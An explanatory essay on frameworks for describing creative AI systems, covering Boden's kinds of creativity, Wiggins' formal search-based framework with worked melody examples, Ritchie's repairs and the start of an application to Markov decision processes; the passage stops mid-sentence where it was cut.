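# Creativity in AI systems: frameworks for describing, analysing and comparing them

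## What is meant by a creative program

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs whose work people would call creative if a person had done it, such as composing music, painting, making jokes, proving theorems or finding an unexpected way round an obstacle. Researchers in the field build such programs and try to describe precisely what the programs do, in order to compare them with one another or with humans. Describing them precisely is hard largely because "creative" has several meanings, and a program can satisfy some of them while plainly failing others.

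A music program from the 1980s shows the difficulty. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*, Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was stuck on an opera commission in 1981 and began writing code to get past the block. The result was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which analyses a composer's scores and recombines their characteristic patterns into new pieces. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, summarises the method as chopping up and reassembling, under two constraints. Each voice must move from note to note roughly as the voices in the source pieces do, and each fragment must occupy a similar place in the new piece to the one it held in the old one.

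*Algorithmic Music* (Garcia, 2015) describes a test that Hofstadter arranged, in which a pianist played three pieces in the style of Bach, one by EMI, one by the music professor Steve Larson and one by Bach himself. The audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. This was only one audience, and at Hofstadter's own lectures about two thirds of listeners usually picked out the genuine Bach. But at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin.

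Asked whether the program was creative, Cope told Garcia "yes, yes, a million times yes". Hofstadter found all this distressing, but took some comfort in EMI's having no style of its own and depending on earlier composers. An early review, *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, raised the possibility that Cope's own skill as a composer accounted for part of the results. These people disagreed about how much of the music was new, who deserved the credit for it, and whether either question matters if the piece is good, even though they could have agreed about every note.

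### New, valuable and surprising

Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition", which counts an idea as creative if it is both original and effective or, in a common variant, novel and useful. Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the article setting it out is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*, though turning the definition into a score has proved awkward. The definition excludes both a random string of notes, which is almost certainly new but almost certainly worthless, and a photocopy of a Bach chorale, which has all the value of the original but no novelty.

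In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) requires a creative idea to be surprising as well as new and valuable. She distinguishes three sorts of surprise. An idea may be unlikely, like an outsider winning a horse race. It may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had realised was possible. Or it may have seemed impossible until someone had it. Boden also prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which respects, rather than whether it is creative or not.

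Value is the hardest condition for programmers because they have to define it explicitly. Tastes vary between groups and change over time, so many disagreements about creativity are disagreements about value. Value also depends on who selects the work being judged. Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* reports tests of JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). Children generally found jokes that authors had already selected for published joke books funnier than JAPE's. The difference disappeared once the experimenter removed the riddles produced by JAPE's weakest templates.

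"New" also has two senses. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example of P-creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but that does not diminish the girl's achievement. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) mentions programs of both kinds. Some arrived at scientific laws discovered centuries earlier, which is P-creative, and one designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent, which is H-creative.

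Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, so Boden focuses on explaining P-creativity, or how a mind or program reaches an idea it did not already have. Whether someone else had the idea first is a question for historians. A program that has stored an answer is not P-creative when it produces it, however new the answer looks to the person reading it.

### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden's best-known contribution divides creativity into three kinds, according to how the new idea comes about. Two of them depend on what she calls a conceptual space, the set of artefacts, such as tunes or proofs, that the accepted rules of a domain allow. Tonal music, for example, revolves around a home note, the tonic, and its harmony leads away from that note and back again. Most Western listeners absorb these rules without being able to state them, though musicologists can state many of them.

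Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A composer who puts a cuckoo's call into a symphony is combining two things that listeners already know. The combination must also have some point. A cuckoo's call is two notes, the second slightly lower than the first, so it fits easily into a tonal melody, and it brings the countryside to mind. Two sounds picked at random would also make a novel combination, but rarely one that people want to hear.

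In exploratory creativity, the creator finds something new within a fixed set of rules. Writing a new chorale in Bach's style is an example, and the program EMI produced about 5,000 of these. Boden points out that most professional artists and scientists work this way most of the time, and that even Mozart did.

Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, making possible artefacts that it used to exclude. Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone method, for example, gave all twelve notes equal standing and did away with the tonic, which the rules of tonal music forbid. Boden (1994), in *Précis of The creative mind*, distinguishes ideas that were merely improbable from ideas that could not have occurred within the old space. Transformation does not guarantee value. Ball, in *Schoenberg, Serialism and Cognition*, observes that twelve-tone works remain largely unpopular, in some cases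 a century later, and argues that the method undermines the mental habits that let people hear notes as music.

Boden's standard scientific example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string in benzene closes on itself, and changing that one rule opened up aromatic chemistry.

Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether it is a tweak or a transformation. The answer also depends on the starting rules. Schoenberg's move away from tonality counts as transformation if the space is tonal music, but as exploration if the space is every arrangement of the twelve notes.

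The computer scientist Alan Bundy presses this point in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). A rugby team that finds a new tactic explores the rules of rugby. The board that amends those rules transforms the game, but it is also exploring possible rule books, guided by safety and spectacle. When a program alters its own rules, Bundy argues, a human programmer has usually laid out the range of alterations in advance, and so has already done the hard part. Boden's answer to arguments of this kind is that transformation still changes some of the initial rules, while exploration changes none. That seems right, but it does not answer Bundy's worry about who deserves the credit.

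People find combination the easiest of the three, since association comes naturally to human memory. Boden thought it the hardest for machines, which lacked the store of everyday and cultural knowledge needed to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. She was judging the programs of 2009, before language models were trained on a large part of what people have written.

### Search

Computer scientists usually describe this kind of exploring as search. A search needs a set of possibilities, a starting point, permitted steps from one possibility to the next, and a way of judging results. For example, a program might harmonise a melody of twenty notes by choosing one of five chords for each note. It starts with no chords and adds one at a time, so the possibilities include partial harmonisations as well as complete ones. There are 5 to the power of 20 complete harmonisations, about 95 trillion,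 and a machine that checked a million every second would need three years to get through them. The permitted steps define the set, and the program generates only the parts it visits instead of storing the whole set as a list. It therefore needs a good strategy, which is a method for deciding which possibility to develop next and which to abandon. A useful strategy relies on rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as dropping any harmonisation that has already gone wrong by the third chord. Two programs can search the same space with different strategies and produce quite different music, and a poor strategy may never reach a good piece that the rules allow.

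Some researchers dislike the view of creation as problem solving that tends to come with this idea. Colton and Wiggins, in *Computational Creativity*, think it inappropriate to treat a sonata as the solution to a problem, and prefer to speak of generating artefacts that have cultural value. They object mainly to optimisation, where a program searches for the highest score on a fixed measure. They note that the second-best tier of results from evolutionary programs, which breed new candidates from the better old ones, is often more interesting than the top tier. But a search need not aim at a single best answer, so their objection does not rule out describing creation as search.

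### Wiggins' working definition

In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Geraint Wiggins (2006) avoids disputes over what creativity means. He adapts an old definition of artificial intelligence as the performance of tasks that would require intelligence in a human. His working definition of creativity is the performance of tasks that people would deem creative if a human performed them. A creative system is then any collection of processes, natural or automatic, that achieves or simulates such behaviour.

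This definition lets researchers describe how a program works without first establishing that it is conscious or "really" creative, and lets them treat a person and a program in the same terms. Wiggins then largely avoids the word "creativity" and instead discusses two properties of artefacts, novelty and value. An artefact is novel if nothing identical or similar existed before in the context where it appears. Its value is whatever makes it desirable in that context.

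The definition depends on someone's judgement but does not specify whose, and people disagree even about human cases. If a pianist could compose dozens of convincing new mazurkas in the style of Chopin, some would call that creative and others would call it very good pastiche. The definition therefore does not settle whether EMI is creative, but moves the argument from machines to the standards people apply to one another. It also does not address the claim that a creator must intend or understand what it makes.

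Colton and Wiggins (2012) also report a prejudice against software, a tendency to credit the programmer, the user or even the audience before the program. They therefore revise the definition so that the judges are "unbiased observers" and the system has to take on particular responsibilities, such as assessing its own output or inventing new ways of producing it. These responsibilities separate a creative system from a tool like Photoshop. They also bear on the common practice of publishing only a program's best output. If a programmer picks out the one poem in a thousand that is worth reading, the programmer has done a good deal of the creative work.

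Wiggins deliberately leaves surprise off his list of properties. Some researchers had treated it as a property of the creative system, but he considers it an emotion in whoever receives the work, caused either by the novelty of the artefact or, as he says cynically, by the audience's low expectations of the machine. The audience's reaction at the Eastman School supports his view. According to a student who was there, the gasp came when Hofstadter announced which mazurka was whose, so people were astonished by who had composed the music rather than by the music itself. If surprise were a property of the system, the announcement would have made EMI more creative. A program can contain a model of what to expect and register when its own output departs from it, but it is then acting as a listener to its own work, and Wiggins would still place the surprise in the listener.

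### How the field formed

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people regard as the birth of artificial intelligence, listed creativity among its goals. For decades afterwards few researchers took it up directly, and when Boden put a chapter on creativity into a book on artificial intelligence in the 1970s, her friends in the field asked her why on earth she was doing it. Still, the artist Harold Cohen exhibited and sold pictures by his drawing program AARON, and Kemal Ebcioğlu's program CHORAL harmonised chorales so well that only experts could reliably tell the results from Bach's. Colton and Wiggins describe these efforts as isolated, with no shared theory or method. Boden's 1990 book *The Creative Mind* offered the first theoretical framework they know of. A research community formed around 2000, first through workshops and later through an annual conference.

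By then researchers had many programs but no good way to compare them. CHORAL and EMI both produced chorales in the manner of Bach, but CHORAL was an expert system, which follows rules written by its programmer, while EMI recombined fragments of existing scores. A listening test can rank the chorales, but it doesn't reveal this difference or show what either program would have to change to write something Bach's rules forbid. Boden's vocabulary came closer to describing these things, but critics complained that it lacked detail and that it was unclear how the parts fitted together. She had not cleanly separated the rules that define a style from the methods a particular composer uses within it. Wiggins tried to make her ideas more precise by expressing them as sets and rules, with one set of rules for what belongs to the conceptual space, another for how a given creator moves through it,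 and a third for what counts as good.

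## Wiggins' framework: creativity described as search

Wiggins calls the rules of the space R, a creator's way of moving through it T, and the standard of value E. CHORAL and EMI had much the same R but very different Ts. The 2006 paper defines R, T and E, and the machinery that applies them, precisely enough for calculations in a small case.

This invented example is far simpler than anything Wiggins discusses. Melodies have exactly three notes, each C, D, E, F or G. The style (R) requires a melody to end on C and never contain the same note twice in a row. The listener (E) values melodies with a leap of three or more scale steps, which can be between C and F, C and G, or D and G. The composer (T) starts on any note and moves up or down one scale step at a time.

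### The universe

The framework starts with the universe, U, the set of all possible concepts. A concept, in Wiggins' usage, is an artefact either finished or unfinished, so half a tune counts as well as a whole one. He pictures U as a space with enough dimensions to represent anything, in which each distinct concept is a distinct point. Four axioms describe it:

1. U contains every possible concept, including the empty concept ⊤, about which the creator has not yet decided anything: ⊤ ∈ U.
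2. No concept occurs twice: c₁ ≠ c₂ for any two points in U.
3. Every conceptual space C is a subset of U: C ⊆ U.
4. Every conceptual space contains the empty concept: ⊤ ∈ C.

Boden never mentions U explicitly, but Wiggins thinks her account needs it. Transformation is supposed to make available artefacts that the old rules excluded. If the conceptual space, C, already contained every possible concept, a creator could in principle reach them all by exploring, and changing the rules would add nothing. So U must be larger than C. The third axiom, as Wiggins wrote it in 2006, still allows the two to be equal, but he later ruled this out.

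Wiggins prefers not to limit U to one domain, such as music, because creators borrow from other domains by analogy, and a universe containing only tunes would exclude what they borrow. The melody example does limit U to music, which is tidier. Its U contains 156 concepts: 125 complete melodies, 25 two-note openings, five single notes and the empty melody. The counts that follow include only complete melodies.

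### Rules and interpreters

Wiggins expresses the rules in a language, L, defined very loosely as the set of all sequences of symbols from some alphabet. R, T and E are all subsets of L, so they are only text and need two interpreters to apply them.

The first interpreter, written ⟦.⟧, turns a set of rules into a function that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a yes. With R as its input, it picks the conceptual space out of the universe:

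C = ⟦R⟧(U)

In the example, the conceptual space C contains 16 complete melodies, because the last note must be the pitch C, the second can be any of the four other notes, and the first can be any of the four notes that differ from the second.

Scores suit genres better than a yes or no, because genres have vague boundaries. Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* gives the example of a text that is more or less recognisably a story. Wiggins allows for such cases but mostly applies the threshold and works with ordinary sets. Wiggins and Forth (2018), in *Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms*, explain that R also admits a partial artefact even if some ways of completing it would break the rules. For example, the opening E F belongs to the space even if E F G does not.

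The second interpreter, ⟪., ., .⟫, carries out the search. It takes R, T and E and produces a function from one list of concepts to another:

c_out = ⟪R, T, E⟫(c_in)

The lists work as an agenda whose order shows which concepts the creator will develop next. A search that starts from nothing begins with {⊤}. For the one-step composer, applying the function once gives the five single notes, applying it twice gives eight two-note openings, and applying it three times gives 14 complete melodies.

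Textbook search usually takes one item at a time from the head of the agenda. Wiggins' function can take any number of items at once, so it can also represent techniques that combine or compare ideas, as EMI did when it spliced fragments of different chorales. The function operates on all of U, not only C, because a creator's technique may not follow the rules of the style. The interpreter takes R and E as well as T because T may refer to them, although this is not required, and the one-step composer's T refers to neither.

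E uses the first interpreter again. To express what a creator can reach with unlimited time, Wiggins adds a symbol for repetition, so that F◇(X) collects everything that comes from applying F to X any number of times, including none:

F◇(X) = F⁰(X) ∪ F¹(X) ∪ F²(X) ∪ …

The valued concepts within a creator's reach are then

⟦E⟧(⟪R, T, E⟫◇({⊤}))

Read from the inside outwards, the formula starts with the empty concept, applies the technique as often as possible, gathers up the results and keeps those that E values. An exploratory creative system is the combination of all seven parts:

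⟨U, L, ⟦.⟧, ⟪., ., .⟫, R, T, E⟩

Wiggins calls the question of what E should contain fundamentally important but leaves it for another time, so he takes a standard of value as given and works out what follows from it.

### Style and technique

Wiggins uses the example of two musicians harmonising a chorale melody to show why R and T must be separate. An expert organist can harmonise the melody in Bach's style at first sight, while a beginning harmony student struggles. Both may be following the same rules of harmony, R, but using different techniques, T. A theorist with only one set of rules would have to say, wrongly, either that the two work in different styles or that they are doing the same thing.

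T is not enough on its own, however. R represents what a community agrees a chorale is, whereas T belongs to one person. As Ritchie points out, someone can also recognise a good chorale without having a method for producing it. Wiggins and Forth use much the same pair of musicians to distinguish R from E. A first-year student's harmonisation may be correct but worth less than one of Bach's, especially since listeners have had several hundred years to pick out his best.

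Technique may also affect whether people call a process creative. Wiggins and Forth expect people to be less likely to call a program creative if it uses brute-force search or follows very prescriptive hand-written rules than if it has learned general patterns and finds good work efficiently. CHORAL would do badly by that standard, regardless of the quality of its chorales.

Once R and T are separate, a concept can belong to the space and still be out of a creator's reach:

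c ∈ C, but c ∉ ⟪R, T, E⟫◇({⊤})

The melody G D C, for example, obeys both rules of the style, but the one-step composer can never write it, because G to D is a leap. The composer could reach it by changing technique without changing the style. Wiggins calls a change of technique T-transformation and a change to the rules of the space R-transformation. Only R-transformation corresponds to what Boden had in mind.

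### Uninspiration

Boden describes creators who either stay inside the space or change it deliberately. Wiggins thinks real creators don't always behave this way, and he defines several ways they can fail. One is uninspiration, a failure to find anything valued, which he divides into three cases according to where the valued concepts are missing.

Hopeless uninspiration means that the universe contains no valued concepts:

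⟦E⟧(U) = ∅

If the listener in the example insisted on hearing an A, none of the 125 melodies would be acceptable. The system could not fix this itself, so the designer would have to rebuild it.

In conceptual uninspiration, valued concepts may exist, but none of them lies in the conceptual space:

⟦E⟧(⟦R⟧(U)) = ∅

A listener who valued only melodies that end on G would find 25 of them in the universe and none in the style. Wiggins regards this too as a sign of a badly formed system, since there is little point in defining a domain that contains nothing of value. The remedy is to transform R or modify E, though he leaves open how to do either. If R represents an agreement among many people, they also have to agree to the change.

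Generative uninspiration is less serious. The space may contain valued concepts, but the creator's technique does not find them:

⟦E⟧(⟪R, T, E⟫◇({⊤})) = ∅

The one-step composer is in this position. Nine of the 16 melodies in the style contain a big enough leap, but a composer who moves only by step will never write one. Wiggins and Forth illustrate generative uninspiration with a live coder, a musician who writes and edits programs on stage while the programs play. She is generatively uninspired when she has not written an algorithm that produces music she likes.

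The usual remedy is to transform T. Wiggins says that to do this usefully, the creator needs at least one valued concept from inside the space as a guide, but the creator cannot find such concepts itself. He suggests picking at random or consulting an "oracle", which might be a systematic search of the whole space or a helpful user. A systematic search of 16 melodies is trivial and soon finds G D C, from which the composer can learn to leap. It would be much less practical with the 95 trillion harmonisations of a twenty-note melody.

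### Aberration

A technique can also produce concepts that the style forbids. Wiggins calls this aberration, and he chose the negative word deliberately, to reflect the hostility that changes to accepted styles often meet. The aberrant concepts are everything the creator can reach, minus the conceptual space:

B = ⟪R, T, E⟫◇({⊤}) \ ⟦R⟧(U)

The valued ones among them are V = ⟦E⟧(B). If B is not empty, there are again three cases:

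- Perfect aberration (V = B): every aberrant concept is valued. Wiggins' remedy is to revise R so that it includes them all.
- Productive aberration (V is part of B, but neither empty nor the whole): some aberrant concepts are valued. R should expand to take in the valued ones, and T should narrow so that it stops producing the rest.
- Pointless aberration (V = ∅): none is valued. R can stay as it is, and the creator should change T so as to stop producing them.

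The remedies require a learning method that can adjust rules from positive and negative examples. In productive aberration, for example, the valued concepts serve as positive examples for R, and the unvalued ones as negative examples for both R and T. For the live coder, perfect aberration would mean that a program surprises her with music she had not thought of as her kind of thing, and she likes all of it. Productive aberration would be harder for her because she would have to work out which features of the new music to keep.

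In the melody example the one-step composer suffers from pointless aberration as well as generative uninspiration. Of the 14 melodies within reach, only C D C and E D C obey the style. The other 12 break it, and none has a leap. Suppose the composer now adopts a new T, which allows a move to any other note:

| Technique (invented example) | Melodies reached | In the style | Of these, valued | Outside the style | Of these, valued |
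|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale step at a time | 14 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Any move except a repeat | 80 | 16 | 9 | 64 | 29 |

The T-transformation removes the uninspiration, because the composer can now write all 16 melodies in the style, including the nine that the listener values. It also turns the pointless aberration into a productive one, because the listener values 29 of the 64 melodies outside the style. This gives the composer a reason to question the rule about ending on C.

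Wiggins recommends expanding R just enough to include the valued new concepts. One rule that does this exactly is "no immediate repeats, and either an ending on C or a leap of three or more steps", which admits 45 melodies. But this makes the listener's preference part of the definition of the style. Wiggins also says that E needs to be independent of R, so that there can be valued concepts to discover outside the space, and training R on concepts that E rates highly tends to make the two more alike. Dropping the rule about endings would avoid this, but would also admit 35 melodies that nobody values. He acknowledges that the choice of training examples is an open question with a large effect on how the system behaves.

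Another repair is to train T until it matches R. The composer would then write only the 16 permitted melodies and would never come across the other 29. Wiggins warns that this amounts to coaching the system too directly and may restrict what it can create. He thinks transformation depends on aberration, unless the system changes its rules arbitrarily. A system that never leaves a finite space will eventually exhaust it and stop developing.

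### Searching for new rules

Since rules are sequences in L, a creator can search among possible sets of rules much as a composer searches among melodies. Wiggins uses this to define transformation, making precise Bundy's suggestion that changing the rules is itself a kind of exploring. The system that does the transforming has the same seven parts as before, one level up:

⟨L, L_L, ⟦.⟧, ⟪., ., .⟫, R_L, T_L, E_L⟩

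The language L now takes the place of the universe, and its points are rules. A second language, L_L, describes how to build new rules from old ones. R_L selects the acceptable sets of rules, which the interpreters must at least be able to read. T_L specifies how to move from one set to another, and E_L is used to evaluate the result. Wiggins notes that one could repeat the step and search for better ways of searching for rules, but he does not pursue this.

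For Wiggins, a transformation is worthwhile only if it makes available at least one new concept that is valuable under the existing evaluation rules, E. If E could change too, a creator could always succeed by lowering the standard. Kekulé's benzene ring meets this condition. Chemists judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the chemical data, whatever its shape, so the ring could succeed under the standard they had already applied to chains.

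The formula in the paper is weaker than this:

{c | r ∈ ⟪R_L, T_L, E_L⟫◇({R}) and t ∈ ⟪R_L, T_L, E_L⟫◇({T}) and c ∈ ⟦E⟧(⟪r, t, E⟫◇({⊤}))} ≠ ∅

Here r and t are rules that the higher-level search can reach from R and T, and c is a valued concept that the creator can reach with them. The formula doesn't require c to be new; Wiggins states that requirement only in the accompanying text. Since ◇ includes zero applications, r and t can be the original R and T, so a composer who already writes one valued melody would satisfy the formula without changing any rules.

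The condition is easy to meet even with novelty added. Allowing melodies to end on G as well as C adds 16 melodies to the style, nine of them valued, while dropping the rule about endings adds 64, of which 29 are valued. Both changes meet the condition if the composer can leap, and the condition does not rank them. A new R is useful only to a creator whose T can reach what it allows. If the composer can still move only by step, neither change meets the condition, because none of the 14 melodies within reach has value under either version of the style.

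*Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* considers when a system should decide to change its own search. Wiggins offers uninspiration and aberration as possible triggers. These are reasonable because a program could detect either condition from its own output, at least roughly, although it could not be certain that it was uninspired without searching everything it could reach.

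Some recent work with language models follows a similar plan. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a method in which the model first proposes altered rules R′ and then looks for a solution under them. With P for the problem, H for requirements that must not change and s for a solution, the two stages are

p(R′ | P, H, R) · p(s | P, H, R′)

The method keeps a change of rules only if it preserves the original task and its core difficulty and opens up a meaningfully different region of solutions. This is much stricter than requiring one new valued concept. The fixed requirements also guard against rule changes that merely turn the problem into an easier one.

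### Is transformation more significant than exploration?

Boden generally ranks transformation above exploration. Wiggins thinks the ranking fails if one looks only at what the creator produces, and he constructs cases on both sides. A space may be so convoluted that some valuable concept in it is extremely hard to find. A creator who finds it where everyone else has failed has achieved something important without changing any rules. On the other side, someone might change R so that the new space is

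C′ = C ∪ {c}

which is the old space with a single concept added. This is an R-transformation, but unless c is very significant in itself, it is hard to see why it should outrank the difficult discovery.

The difficult discovery counts against Boden's ranking however strictly one defines transformation. A defender of Boden can object to the second case, because most people would call adding one exception to a rule book a tweak. Ritchie remarks that people who think of transformation as radical change might want a stronger definition than his, which also lets a transformation differ from the old space in only one element.

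The boundary between the two is also not sharp enough to support a ranking. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference as one of degree. Sometimes a search must break a hard constraint to enter a region, and sometimes only a bias in the search keeps it out. These obstacles correspond fairly well to limits in R and limits in T, and Wiggins concedes that an outside observer often cannot tell which kind a creator has overcome.

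Boden's view still has some support. Wiggins accepts that almost any change to R that people value amounts to a paradigm shift, if only a small one, because a community shares R, whereas a change in T affects one creator. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) sets out a graphical model of scientific change and proves that modifying the model's axioms has the most transformative potential. This fits the intuition that deep changes matter most, but the result only ranks modifications by their potential. It does not show that a given change of axioms will produce anything better than brilliant work within the old ones.

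Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, further weaken the link between transformation and its products. They imagine a customer in a record shop who names songs one by one as examples of "grey music" while the assistant tries to work out what the genre is. On their account, transformation happens when a learner like the assistant changes hypothesis. They argue that novelty is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since the assistant might keep the old hypothesis after hearing a new song, or change it after hearing a familiar one again. Novelty becomes necessary only if the learner uses the set of songs heard so far without regard to order or repetition, because then a repeated song changes nothing. If a creator can transform its rules without meeting anything new, transformation alone cannot make the outcome significant.

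Wiggins is right that transformation is not always more significant than exploration, but transformation may still usually matter more. In the later version of the framework, he says that a system limited to exploring is unlikely to create something that changes the world, though it might.

### Must a creator know its own rules?

Wiggins argues that transformation is special in one respect, which is that the creator must in some sense be aware of the rules it is applying. To search the space of possible rules, it has to express its own rules in the higher-level language before it can alter them. If the rules change by a happy accident, he calls the result "serendipitous" creativity rather than transformational. He likes this conclusion partly because it agrees with a common view in the philosophy of art, that self-awareness separates the artist from the craftsperson.

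How hard Wiggins' condition is to meet depends on what awareness means. In *Aspects of Self-awareness*, Linkola, Kantosalo and colleagues define a system as aware of some part of itself if it can both monitor that part (reflection) and adjust it (control). They call a system generator-aware if it can monitor and adjust its own process of generation, and hold that this gives it transformational ability. Their example is a program that makes metaphors. It monitors which pairings of subject and image it produces, checks whether its way of choosing them is performing poorly, and adjusts the weights it uses to choose. This requires nothing like consciousness, so on this definition Wiggins' condition is quite easy to satisfy.

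It is still not clear that transformation always requires awareness. Linkola and colleagues admit that their model poorly suits systems in which creativity emerges from many simple agents interacting and no component is explicitly aware of the others. Such a group might drift from one style to another without any member representing the style as a set of rules. Wiggins could classify the change as serendipity, but then his claim that transformation needs awareness would be true mainly because of how he defines transformation.

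His own remedies for aberration are also hard to reconcile with the condition. They require a learning method that revises R from examples of valued and unvalued concepts. A program that applied the method to the 29 valued melodies would end up with a different style, which is R-transformation by his definition. It would need to store its current rules and be able to overwrite them, but not to consider them as rules or compare them with alternatives. The learners that Espírito Santo and colleagues describe need even less. A learner in their theory is any function from a sequence of examples to a hypothesis, including what they call a dumb visionary, which returns the same hypothesis whatever the examples.

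The condition therefore holds in a weak sense. A creator can change its rules by searching among alternatives only if some part of the system can access and alter those rules. The formalism doesn't imply the stronger sense, in which the creator understands and chooses its rules as an artist might.

### The 2019 version and the history of music

*A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) revises the 2006 paper without changing its basic design. Conceptual spaces are now strict subsets of the universe U (C ⊂ U), as the argument for having a universe already required. Agendas are now sequences, and each remedy appears next to the condition it treats. The revision also adds a short account of combining ideas, in which a creator takes components of concepts from two conceptual spaces and makes something that may belong to a third. Since all the spaces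 lie inside U, the framework can represent the result without any additions.

Wiggins' 2019 chapter also answers the complaint that exploratory creativity is just ordinary search. Unlike ordinary search, a creative system usually has no test that recognises a solution, and may not have a clear problem to solve. It can develop several concepts together, so its paths form a lattice rather than a tree. It also separates the limits of the space from the standard of quality, and can change its own rules. Wiggins concludes that ordinary search is a special case of a creative system, and that heuristic search programs show creative behaviour under his definition. That definition is very broad and includes many route planners.

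The chapter's main addition is a sketch of Western art music from the tenth century to the twentieth. In it, U is all possible pieces of music, complete or partial. Each style has its own R, each composer has a T and each listener has an E. Wiggins presents the sketch as one possible analysis, and he cites work by Pablo Gervás showing that people with different aims will apply the framework differently.

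Wiggins' example starts with modal music, mostly single melodies or melodies sung in parallel. For several centuries composers explored the modal space, adding independent voices and richer harmony without changing its rules. Listeners had heard the major third as a dissonance that had to resolve, but by the fifteenth century they accepted it in the closing chords of a piece. Wiggins attributes the new sound to exploration and its retention to E.

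Wiggins places the first significant change of R in the time of J. S. Bach, when well-tempered tuning made every key usable. Earlier tuning had allowed only a limited number of scales to be played in tune. He prefers to call this a change of R because the new tonal space contained many pieces that would have been unmusical in the old tuning. It could also be described as a change of T, with composers confining themselves to the tonal part of the modal space. He says musicians chose the new tuning deliberately for its greater range, and he thinks they probably saw what the right tuning would make possible before they found one that achieved it, which would satisfy his awareness condition.

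On the question of significance, Wiggins points out that Haydn defined the classical style and Mozart improved on it. Whether Mozart was the more creative, as people widely assume, therefore depends on whether one is asking about the style or the pieces. The example also shows that the music people value most need not come from the composer who changed the practice most.

Through the Romantic period, composers stretched tonality while listeners grew more tolerant of dissonance. In the twentieth century, some listeners began to value experiments in method as much as the resulting music. Both developments involve changes in E, as the acceptance of the third did. The framework has names for changes in R and T but doesn't describe how E changes, and Wiggins and Forth also leave that for future work. If the sketch is right, this is a large gap, because so much of the sketch depends on changes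 of taste.

Schoenberg's abandonment of the key note is the clearest R-transformation in the sketch, since he made it consciously, and no complete twelve-note piece belongs to the tonal space. It also forced a change of T, because techniques designed for tonal music would not work in the new space, and Schoenberg and his followers had to develop their own method. Wiggins remarks that society's E has not yet changed enough for these composers to become popular.

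## The framework applied to a learning agent, and its repairs

Wiggins applies his framework to the history of music by hand, and another historian could divide the same events differently between R, T and E. A computer program is a stricter test of the framework because the program's parts already have exact definitions. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) applies the framework to agents that learn by trial and error, which people increasingly call creative, but mostly on intuition. The paper translates the standard mathematical description of a learning agent into Wiggins' terms, so that his definitions of transformation, aberration and uninspiration apply to any agent described that way. It starts from Graeme Ritchie's 2012 repair of the framework.

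### Ritchie's repairs

Ritchie accepted Wiggins' main ideas but found gaps and small errors in the definitions. Wiggins lists the universe, U, among the seven parts of each creative system, although U is the same for every system. Ritchie leaves U out of the individual systems and gives each one a subset of U, called P, which contains the possibilities that system can consider. For a painting program, P might be every grid of coloured pixels, and for a poetry program, every finite sequence of words.

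Wiggins' definition of search also contains a slip. Repeating his search function produces lists of concepts, but his formula for the valued concepts a search can reach treats the results as single concepts. Ritchie adds a step that extracts the concepts from the lists. He also lets a search start from any set of existing concepts, not just the empty one, and stop after a fixed number of steps, as real programs must.

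Wiggins' account of transformation had a more serious gap. His higher-level search looks through expressions in the language L, but a creative system needs three sets of rules, and he did not explain how one expression could represent all three. The search also never produced a new system. It only sorted candidates by whether they were acceptable, valued or reachable, and the definitions did not establish when one system was a transformation of another. Ritchie's higher level searches through complete triples of acceptability, value and search method. He calls a new system a revision of the old one if the two differ and this search can reach the new one from the old. A revision is also a transformation if it changes which concepts the system accepts. A composer who changes only technique has therefore made a revision but not a transformation, though Wiggins would call it a T-transformation.

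Ritchie's exploratory creative system has four parts, (P, N, V, Q):

- P is the set of possible concepts.
- N (for norms) scores how acceptable each concept is, from 0 to 1. It does the work of R.
- V (for value) scores how good each concept is, from 0 to 1. It does the work of E.
- Q (for quest) takes N and V and produces the search method. It does the work of T.

The language and its interpreters become optional, because N, V and Q are already the functions that the interpreters would have produced.

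Lahikainen and colleagues point out that one of the repairs, Ritchie's definition of hopeless uninspiration, doesn't specify whether the valued concepts are missing from P or from the whole of U. They settle on P. The distinction matters because a poetry program with nothing valuable in its P might still do well if its designer gave it another medium.

### A Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts one step at a time in an environment. An invented example needs only six cells arranged as a staircase, with A, B and C in the top row, D and E below A and B, and F below D. The process has four components:

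- The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the six cells.
- The actions are what it can do, here move right or move down.
- The transition probabilities, Pr(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this grid every move succeeds, but on an icy floor the agent might sometimes slide the wrong way.
- The reward is a number the agent receives after each transition. Here it is 1 for moving from D to F and 0 for anything else.

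"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's behaviour is specified separately by the policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. This agent initially goes right with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Each run starts at A and ends after two moves, at C, E or F. Only two moves down earn the reward, so the agent gets it in 1 per cent of runs.

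The agent tries to maximise its return, G, which in this example is the total reward still to come. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there:

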